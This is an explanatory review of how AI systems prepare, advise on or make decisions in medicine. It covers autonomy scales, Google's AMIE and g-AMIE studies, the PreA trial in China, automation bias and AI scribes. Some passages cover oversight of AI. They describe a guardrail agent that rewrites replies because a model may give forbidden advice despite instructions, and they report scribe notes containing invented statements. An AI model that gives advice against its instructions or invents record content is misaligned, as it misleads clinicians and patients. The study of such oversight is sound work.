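# AI that prepares and AI that decides: professional authority in medicine and other high-stakes work

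## What separates preparing a decision from making it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to decisions that law and custom have long left to trained people, such as what illness a patient has, whether to believe an asylum seeker's account, whether a child is safe at home, and whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. How much they contribute varies. A hospital can use a program only to sort a patient's records before the doctor reads them, or it can also have the program name the likely illness, or let it order a blood test without a doctor reviewing the order.

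Three terms distinguish these roles. A *preparatory tool* collects, sorts, summarises or drafts material for a professional who will make the decision. An *advisory tool* recommends a conclusion or an action, which the professional may accept or reject. A *delegated decision* is one that the system carries out without a professional approving that particular case, although somebody has approved something beforehand, usually a rule about which cases the system may handle.

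*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps), distinguishes preparing from advising. At its lowest level, "Assist", a system may retrieve, summarise and present information but may not recommend a course of action. At the next level, "Recommend", it may do so, but a human still makes the decision and carries it out. The levels apply to individual actions, so one product can operate at several levels at once.

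Many of the newer products are *conversational systems*, which use a large language model to exchange text or speech with a patient, client or professional. A conversational system can hold any of the three roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A designer can restrict a very capable model to sorting files or let a crude one act alone. The paper sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

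### The "Greek Oracle"

Doctors argued about the proper role of diagnostic programs decades before language models existed. In the 1970s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which was meant to diagnose across all of general internal medicine. A physician translated the case into findings from the program's vocabulary of about 5,000, typed them in and watched the program work towards an answer. A single case typically took 60 to 90 minutes, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010).

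Randolph Miller joined the project as a medical student and later turned against its design. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had tried to make diagnostic programs do too much, and that this helped explain why so few physicians used them. In the oracle model, the program takes in the facts and gives a diagnosis while the physician waits. Miller came to see that physicians usually have some ideas about a hard case and need quick help with a specific problem.

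The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, ran on desktop computers and gave that sort of help in seconds or a few minutes. A physician could enter four findings (a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure) and get back a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses. Or the physician could name a diagnosis and have the program list the findings that fitted it, the expected findings that were absent, and what to check next. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, called the physician the system's "pilot". He also concluded that studies should measure the physician and the program working together, rather than the program alone.

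The idea has returned with newer technology. In the opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents*, Zhai (2026) proposes an "AI Resident" that would prepare packages of low-risk, routine work, with sources attached, for a clinician to review.

### Four functions and five levels

Engineering psychologists met the same problem in cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided an operator's work into four functions:

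- acquiring information
- analysing it
- selecting a decision
- carrying the decision out

A designer can automate each of them separately and to a different degree. A plain infusion pump delivers a drug at an exact rate for hours, so it is highly automated in carrying out a decision, but it has no part in choosing the drug. A program that picks the drug and leaves a nurse to inject it by hand has the opposite profile. Most hospital systems therefore have no single level of automation, and two products with the same label may have little in common.

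The model includes a ten-step scale for choosing a decision. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Further up, it narrows the options, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next step, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at the top, the computer acts without involving the human at all. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A physician who receives a finished history has the new job of checking a history they did not take.

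The four functions describe the machine's share of the work, but not who gave permission for it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, sets out a five-level clinical scale centred on permission. At A0 the system only informs, and at A1 it also advises. At A2, "human-confirmed execution", the system prepares an action and a person releases it. At A3, "bounded delegated action", it acts by itself within set limits, and at A4, "adaptive autonomous management", it manages the work and adapts as it goes. The level depends on whether the system can execute an action and whether a human has to authorise it in each case. Each level applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, never to a whole product.

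Two boundaries matter most on this scale. Liu and Liu call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the system offers information or advice, and a person who agrees must still turn that into an action. At A2, the system prepares an action that is ready to execute, but a human must give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" first. The delegation boundary is between A2 and A3. Past it, the system may execute an action without anyone authorising the case at the time.

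Each word of that authorisation rule excludes certain practices. A veto window, in which an order goes out unless somebody objects within ten minutes, is excluded because silence is not explicit authorisation. Signing forty waiting orders with one click at the end of a shift is explicit but hardly case-specific. Signing without opening the chart is not informed. A hospital that tolerates these habits is operating much closer to A3 on the ward, even though its policy documents describe an A2 system.

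In the terms used above, A0 is a preparatory tool, A1 and A2 are advisory tools, and A3 and A4 cover delegated decisions. A2 is hard to classify because the professional may still refuse, so the system only advises, but accepting an order takes one click while refusing or changing it takes thought. A2 also covers some conversational systems that prepare advice for a professional to release to a patient. Under *asynchronous oversight*, the professional reviews the conversation after it ends and before any advice reaches the patient.

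Other writers also draw the main line between advice and delegated action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places the critical transition at Level 3, where AI moves from advising to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. A diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, uses the more familiar terms of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. A human in the loop approves an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts independently and steps in if needed, so this arrangement is already past the delegation boundary.

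Agreement among frameworks is weak evidence that the levels work in practice. Liu and Liu present their framework as a viewpoint and leave it to independent evaluation to test whether different people would give the same system the same level. They also accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, rather than treating higher levels as a goal.

### One patient at five levels

A hypothetical 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department at two in the morning with pressure in his chest. His first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, is borderline. If a second test a few hours later showed a rising level, that would point to a heart attack. This section uses the order for that second test as its example.

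At A0 the system sorts his old records, medicines, heart tracing and intake answers onto one page. The physician reads the page, thinks of a second troponin test and orders it. At A1 the system adds a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of conditions that could explain his symptoms. It puts a heart attack at the top and recommends repeating the test. A physician who agrees still has to write the order. At A2 the system has already filled in the order with the right patient, test and time, and the order needs a signature.

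At A3, the hospital has authorized the system in advance to order a repeat troponin for any adult with chest pain and a borderline first result. The order goes straight to the nurse who draws the blood, and the physician finds it in the chart afterwards. Hospitals already give similar authority to triage nurses when a standing protocol lets them send blood before a doctor has seen the patient. At A4, the system runs the whole work-up through the night. It reads the second result, moves the next test forward, orders a scan, and changes the plan as results arrive.

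| Level | Who gathers | Who proposes | Who can release the order | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | System | Physician | Physician | Physician, by not ordering |
| A1 | System | System, as advice | Physician, by writing the order | Physician, by not ordering |
| A2 | System | System, as a finished order | Physician, by signing | Physician, by not signing |
| A3 | System | System | System, within limits the hospital set | Staff who notice before the blood draw; the hospital, by suspending the permission |
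| A4 | System, which also chooses what to find out next | System, with a plan it keeps revising | System | The supervising physician, if there is still time; the hospital |

The last column shows that the effect of a physician doing nothing, whether busy, doubtful or asleep, changes at A3. Up to A2 the order is stopped, but from A3 on it goes through unless somebody notices and stops it.

For a blood test this may hardly matter, since an unnecessary one only means an extra needle stick for the man. It matters a great deal for a blood thinner, which can help in a heart attack but can kill a patient whose pain comes from a tear in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. A physician who recognises the tear an hour later can cancel the order, but the patient has already had the dose. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues more generally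 that the right to override gives no effective control once timely correction is no longer possible. It proposes automatically suspending or narrowing the system's permissions when the margin for recovery shrinks, until a human has reassessed the case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that human oversight matters most before a serious or irreversible action and least as a nominal final check.

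Because levels apply to actions, one system could reasonably be at A3 for the troponin test and at A1 for the blood thinner in the same patient. Levels can also differ between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes that a system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support the clinician on the others. A man with an inherited weakness of the aorta might not meet the criteria, and his order would then go to a physician.

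Agents in clinical use remain "substantially human-supervised", according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*. But the physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* already distinguished, without prompting from the interviewers, between a tool they consult and a system to which they hand part of the workflow. One nurse welcomed the idea of handing over organisational work but still wanted to know what the system was doing.

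### Who signs and who decides

All of these levels concern permission, which can differ from influence. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. *Effective authority* is actual influence over the outcome, whoever signs. At A2 the physician has all of the formal authority over the troponin order. The physician's effective authority depends on whether there is time to open the chart, whether the page shows where its contents came from, and whether the physician knows enough to disagree.

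According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI in nursing, effective control requires a reviewer who has adequate information, time, competence and independence, can see what the system is doing, and has a practical way to interrupt or correct it. A required signature documents that a review took place, but not that these conditions were met. The paper also treats accountability, meaning who has to explain a decision, investigate a failure and put it right, as separate from both execution and decision authority. It found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error among the reports it covered.

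A computer can easily influence decisions without any formal authority, and researchers had measured this effect by 1976. In a trial that Miller recounts in his 2002 lecture, nine physicians worked with and without computer reminders about their patients' conditions and drugs. They responded to 51 per cent of 327 relevant events with the reminders and to 22 per cent of 385 events without them. The computer could not order or forbid anything, yet its reminders more than doubled the response rate, and the trial's author thought that they prevented errors. Effective authority in a machine is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the machine's output is wrong.

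*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a *commission error*, which is acting on a system's wrong output. For example, the physician gives the 58-year-old a blood thinner because the system listed a heart attack first, when in fact his aorta is tearing. An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not mention it. For example, the sorted history leaves out that the man's father died of a torn aorta, and the physician doesn't ask. Doctors also miss torn aortas without such a system, so blaming it for either error requires knowing the professional's *unaided accuracy*, which is how often he or she is right without the system's output.

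## What happens when an AI system interviews patients before the clinician does?

An AI system that takes a patient's history needs some working idea of the diagnosis to choose its questions well, even if its job is only to gather information for the clinician. A physician who hears about chest pain, for example, asks whether it spreads to the back because a torn aorta is one possible cause. The system's designers have to decide whether to show that working idea to the patient, the clinician, both or neither.

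Researchers have tried several of these arrangements with actors, at a clinic in Boston, and in busy Chinese hospitals. So far they have learned more about how the interviews go than about their effect on the clinician's decision.

### Keeping the diagnosis from the patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a conversational system that takes a history and works towards a diagnosis. Health systems generally reserve individual diagnoses and treatment plans for licensed professionals, so in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews the patient and leaves the advice to a physician. They modelled this on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves while a physician remains accountable.

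The restriction covers "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation about what that patient should do. Suggesting a blood test or a change of diet counts.

The interview has three phases. During intake, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, how it developed, other symptoms and the patient's relevant background. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has reported and uses it to guide the next question. The second phase begins once g-AMIE has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a limit on the number of turns. At every turn in this phase, it revises its list of candidate conditions and asks questions that would help distinguish between them. In the last phase, it gives the patient a summary, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

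A separate program, the guardrail agent, screens every reply before the patient sees it. This check is needed because worried patients press for advice, and a model tuned to be helpful may give it even when instructed not to. When the guardrail agent detects advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to avoid delaying the conversation.

People disagree about where advice begins. To calibrate the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, with 80 per cent agreement. The final labels came from the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail model matched those labels about 96 per cent of the time. In the later test, an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, and g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities. In another conversation, it gave a kind of advice when it suggested that the patient keep a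 more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

After the interview, another program writes up the case as a SOAP note, a standard medical format whose initials stand for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. It first records what the patient reported and any measurements, such as a temperature taken at home. It uses those sections and the transcript to write the assessment, which is a differential diagnosis with reasons, and then a plan of tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. Finally, it drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

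g-AMIE withholds a diagnosis from the patient but drafts one for the physician. It is a preparatory tool in the conversation and an advisory tool in the note, where it supplies the diagnosis, the plan and the wording. This would be A2, human-confirmed execution, on Liu and Liu's scale. g-AMIE's candidate diagnoses also influence the history, because it chose many of its questions to test them.

The physician works from a review screen that the researchers call the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. Ten outpatient physicians helped design it, and all of them wanted the SOAP format and access to the full conversation. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no advice until the physician has made that decision.

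This is asynchronous oversight, which is practical because no physician has to be on duty while the patient types. Vedadi and colleagues contrast it with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan Health, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. Mo can serve only as many patients as the available doctors can watch. The drawback of asynchronous review is that if the interview turns up signs of an emergency, the physician doesn't learn of them until opening the case.

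### What the reviewing physicians changed

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in the style of a medical school practical exam, with actors playing patients from 60 written scenarios. Half of the scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently, and the other half did not. Actors played each scenario by text chat once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both human control groups had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and patient messages.

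Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Independent physicians graded the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
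| Top diagnosis correct (top-1 accuracy) | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the patient message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits left diagnostic quality no better | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Favourable grade for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The physicians probably scored poorly on withholding advice more because the task was unusual than because they were careless. Medical schools teach students to link their questions to a diagnosis, and practicing physicians tell patients what they think. Before the reviewer had seen the case, one physician told a patient that she would order blood work to adjust an epilepsy drug. None of the clinicians had trained for this kind of interview. The scores also depended on a single grader, who judged whether each conversation contained advice. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the comparison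 as a measure of how good these clinicians are in normal practice.

The accuracy figures come from an automated grader that compared each diagnosis with the scenario's answer. The grader ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same Google model that g-AMIE used, but this is less worrying because human graders also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. Counting the whole differential instead of only the first entry raised g-AMIE's accuracy to 91.7 per cent. Every group's plans were much weaker than its diagnoses. g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5 per cent of the next steps in the answer key, compared with 32.9 and 34.1 per cent for the control groups.

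Reviewers accepted 93.3 per cent of g-AMIE's patient messages, but they also made many edits and considered many of them clinically significant. Editing improved g-AMIE's draft diagnosis in only 4 of 60 scenarios, left its quality unchanged in 43, and made it worse in 13 (21.7 per cent).

Part of the explanation may be statistical, since a good draft has much more room to get worse than to improve. The same reviewers more often improved the weaker notes from the control groups. Reviewers and graders may also have wanted different things from a note, because the study did not tie the cases to a particular clinic. The diagnostic score also does not measure some of the reviewers' useful work, such as removing invented details and adding instructions about when to seek urgent care, which does not necessarily change the diagnosis.

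Even so, the graders judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, and in 43.3 per cent they thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. The 93.3 per cent acceptance rate therefore shows that physicians could work with the drafts, but it is poor evidence that they caught the problems in them.

Review took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier AMIE study, so differences between the studies could account for some of the gap. In this experiment, g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than those prepared by humans, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding. They also wanted more choices than the two on the screen, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

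No group in the experiment received an ordinary consultation, with one physician asking the questions and giving the advice, so the results can't show whether patients would do better with g-AMIE and a reviewer than with a doctor alone. The study also used text, actors and cases with known answers, which made it tidier than care for real patients. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

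### Real patients, with a physician watching

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments completed a text interview with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician. These appointments were for new problems that needed prompt attention, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

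After taking the history and checking it with the patient, this version of AMIE did present a list of possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, for the patient to raise at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary that included the same list. AMIE also produced a management plan, but the researchers kept it for later grading and showed it to neither the patient nor the clinician.

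A review after the conversation would have come too late to stop a patient reading something harmful, so the team used live supervision. An internist watched each conversation through a shared screen, with instructions to step in for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- potential clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

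No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients during conversations three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. They also spoke to every patient afterwards and had instructions to correct any errors they had noticed. Patients therefore experienced AMIE with a physician supervising.

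None of the hundred conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but a problem that occurs in 3 per cent of conversations could be absent from a sample that small. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health, and required participants to use a laptop or desktop computer. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

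Of the 100 patients, 98 went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis, or something very close to it, was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90 per cent of cases, among its first three in 75 per cent, and its first suggestion in 56 per cent. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Many urgent care complaints clear up by themselves, and the best available answer is then the clinician's diagnosis at the time.

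Other physicians graded AMIE's diagnoses and plans against the clinicians', without being told whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans scored better on practicality and cost, perhaps because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record. The clinicians could also read AMIE's interview and its list of diagnoses before making their own, so the two sets of opinions were not independent, and any help the clinicians got from AMIE's list would have raised their scores.

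It is unclear how often the clinicians read the material. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27 per cent) they said they had had no chance to look at it beforehand. AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. For the other 44 surveyed visits, the responses suggest that the clinician had read something. Clinicians found the preparation helpful in 75 per cent of these visits, and in 57 per cent they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

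The last figure is the hardest to interpret, because a change might be a better question, an unnecessary test or a missed illness caught in time. The study can't show which, or whether AMIE made visits shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients safer, because it had no comparison group of similar patients who saw the same clinicians without an AMIE interview. The clinicians might have reached the same conclusions anyway. Patients felt more positive about AI after the interview, but they had also just talked to an attentive physician, which may explain their warmer attitudes.

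In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) state that the design supports no quantitative claims about efficacy against a clinic's usual way of working. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial that could support such claims, a comparison with standard practice at Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

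### Shorter consultations in western China

By then, a randomised trial of a different system had supplied the missing comparison group. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, short for "preassessment", at two teaching hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a family doctor. The specialist then has no referral letter and only a few minutes with each patient. PreA interviews the patient on a phone and writes a referral report for the specialist.

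Besides the patient's history, PreA's report includes one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and recommended tests and treatments. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, points out that the trial therefore tested a broader intervention than collecting a patient's complaint.

Before the trial, the developers tried training PreA on 515 recordings of local consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres. Tests on 300 simulated patients showed that this made the system worse. The retrained version reproduced the habits of rushed doctors, including an unfriendly tone, and failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30 per cent of cases. For the trial, the developers instead used the version they had refined with patients, clinicians and other local people.

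The final analysis covered 2,069 participants, most of them patients and the rest family members or other carers. The researchers had randomly assigned 691 to use PreA alone, 689 to use it with help from staff, and 689 to a control arm that did not use it. Each participant then saw one of 111 specialists across 24 medical disciplines. Just before the consultation, the specialist read PreA's report or, for the control arm, a slip giving only the patient's age and sex.

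Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for the control arm, a reduction of 76 seconds, or 28.7 per cent. Specialists spent about 11 seconds of that on extra reading beforehand. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so only the specialists saved time. Staff assistance made no detectable difference, which suggests that most of these patients could use PreA without help.

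Patients who had used PreA also rated communication with the specialist as easier than patients in the control arm did (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5), but they knew which arm they were in, which could have influenced their answers. Specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 for helpfulness in coordinating care and the control slips at 1.73. The slips gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been more helpful. Comparing PreA's reports with a nurse's notes or a paper questionnaire would have been a harder test.

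Participating physicians saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside the trial. This comparison was not randomised. Tao and colleagues matched physicians on factors including specialty, seniority and shift, but those who joined may have differed in other ways, and physicians have some control over their own pace.

### Did the specialists decide differently?

The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report, which is enough time to see a suggested diagnosis but hardly enough to study a history. Tao and colleagues saw a danger that physicians might simply adopt the chatbot's assessment, and checked the physicians' later notes for signs of it.

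The researchers randomly sampled 876 notes, 576 from the two PreA arms and 300 from the control arm. They trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to identify which patients had used PreA, then tested it on the rest. If the reports had consistently changed the physicians' notes, the program should have been able to detect the difference. Its F1 score, which combines how many PreA notes it found with how often it was right when it flagged one, was 0.57. Because about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients, tossing a coin would score about the same.

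The researchers also compared the notes part by part. They compared the text of the history and physical examination, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments the physician had recorded. None of these comparisons showed a significant difference either.

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the study's design had already made copying difficult. The report appeared on the patient's phone so that physicians could not paste it into their notes. A physician could still have adopted an idea from the report and written it in their usual words.

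Counting diagnoses is a particularly crude way to detect the report's influence. If a specialist would have written "bronchitis" but reads "pneumonia" in the report and writes that instead, the decision changes but the number of diagnoses doesn't. Effects can also cancel out across patients if the report corrects some physicians and misleads others. And because patients rather than physicians were randomised, a specialist who picked up a useful habit from PreA's reports could have applied it to control patients too, making the arms look more alike.

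Failing to find a difference between two groups does not show that they are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller. Tao and colleagues tested only whether they could detect a difference between PreA's reports and physicians' notes, and the notes were often incomplete. In a given category, roughly a quarter to a third of them had nothing to compare.

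When physicians had recorded a diagnosis, it nearly always agreed with PreA's. The two matched in 66.7 per cent of all cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7 per cent; in the rest, the notes were blank. This could mean PreA was usually right, the specialists usually followed it, or some mixture of the two. The trial did not establish what was wrong with each patient, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

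Judging by the specialists' feedback, the suggestions probably had at least some influence. Of the 111 physicians, 72 found PreA useful or very useful for making decisions. PreA was supposed to be preparation for a consultation, but when asked what they valued most, 63 of those 72 named the preliminary diagnostic suggestions, more than the 56 who named the history. Some may have liked the suggestions for confirming their own view.

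### When only the patient talks to the chatbot

In two later trials, patients used a chatbot and nothing was sent to the clinician. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), one of the two, included 802 American adults who used Google's health app. Some talked to an agent that took them through the reason for the visit, what to expect, general information, questions to ask and a summary, in that order. The rest used a plain chatbot built on the same model.

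Among survey respondents, 73.8 per cent of those who used the structured agent felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0 per cent of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians who read a sample of the conversations also rated the agent's preparation as more comprehensive. But their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so patients' sense of being prepared was a poor guide to how clinicians would rate the preparation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and a survey two weeks later received responses for only 95 of the 866 conversations. Tan and colleagues leave the effect on the visit itself to future studies.

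In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for that effect and found one. They worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, where patients who booked online were randomly offered a chatbot, usually about a day before the appointment. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8 per cent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it brought up diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues link this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since recommending a drug that harms someone is riskier for a company than recommending an unnecessary test.

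The physicians' decisions moved in the same direction. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of the patients with access used it, and the estimated effects among them were much larger, at 27 points fewer prescriptions and 16 points more testing. It is unclear whether this was good for them. Overprescribing is common in Chinese hospitals, but some of the prescriptions that physicians didn't write may have been appropriate. The study found no evidence of worse health in the short term.

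A 27-point effect would probably have been visible even in PreA's smaller sample of notes. An effect of four or five points could easily have been missed, because chance alone can shift a rate by that much with about 300 notes in a group. The two systems also influenced visits in different directions, since PreA gave the specialist a suggested diagnosis and tests, while the Sichuan chatbot made patients wary of medicines before they saw the clinician. The findings are therefore compatible, but together they weaken the case for assuming that an interview before the visit does not affect the clinician's judgement.

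In Sichuan, information from the chatbot could reach the physician only through the patient. The chatbot's effects were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' input and largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority.

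## Can a summary or draft steer the professional's decision?

A preparatory tool makes no recommendation, but it may still influence the professional's judgement. Aviation psychologists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. They compared displays that described a situation with displays that gave the pilot instructions, and looked at what happened when each was wrong.

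### Pilots flying into ice

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The displayed information was sometimes inaccurate.

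Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots with none. Performance suffered most with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Wrong instructions did more harm than wrong descriptions, which supports the distinction between preparatory and advisory tools. But the pilots with status displays received no instructions, and bad information still left them worse off than having none.

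A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments, including this one. It ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and correlated the ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over, so more automation went with better routine work and worse recovery. Six of the experiments compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action, and the correlations in those were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90.

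The −0.90 figure rests on very little data, because some of those six experiments did not measure recovery from a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that results of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. A breakdown is also an imperfect model for a bad summary, because an operator who has to take over knows that the automation has stopped, while a summary that omits an allergy looks like any other.

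### Four routes of influence

A system that only prepares material can still influence a decision through:

- what it leaves out
- what it puts first
- how it words a finding
- what its draft makes easiest to do

All four could occur on a single page about the 58-year-old man with chest pain. The system could write only true sentences and still leave out his father's torn aorta, put his smoking and high cholesterol at the top, write "chest pressure" where he had said "tearing", and attach a half-written referral to a heart clinic.

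Researchers have studied these routes unevenly. They have counted omissions many times and have watched physicians handle drafts, but the evidence on wording is mostly examples. Order is the least studied, and none of the language-model experiments described below tested whether presenting the same facts in a different order changed decisions. Order probably matters most when the reader is in a hurry, as the specialists in the PreA trial were.

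A small change in wording can present a patient's guess to the physician as a finding. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives an example in which a patient's "I think this is anxiety" becomes "Symptoms caused by anxiety". The same review warns that a summary may give an exact date for the start of an illness when the patient was unsure, or attribute a carer's observation to the patient.

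In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had tried an AI note-taker with actors playing patients. One psychiatrist had asked an actor about hearing voices, and the AI's note read "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist thought this was a good translation into professional language. Bokhari and colleagues were more cautious, because the phrase suggests that the psychiatrist formally assessed the symptom, and the next reader may therefore decide not to assess it again.

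### AI-written visit notes

The note-taker in Dubai was an AI scribe. These systems record a consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft the clinical note, which the clinician edits and approves. The drafting is more than clerical work because the model selects which parts of the conversation belong in the record, and products differ in what they include. *For the record*, a review of the technology by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that when researchers ran several scribes on the same encounter, only 35.8 per cent of the statements were consistent.

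In the review, hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) made up 1.47 per cent of the sentences in the notes, and omissions affected 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. Assessors classed 44 per cent of the hallucinations and 16.7 per cent of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

Multiplying these out gives a major hallucination in about 0.65 per cent of note sentences and a major omission in about 0.58 per cent of transcript sentences. Because a transcript normally has many more sentences than the note made from it, major omissions are likely to be more common per visit than major hallucinations.

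Clinicians are supposed to catch errors in the notes that AI drafts. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But those notes came from speech recognition, where the typical error is a misheard word that the reviewer can see on the page. The result may not hold for a language model that leaves a fact out of a fluent note.

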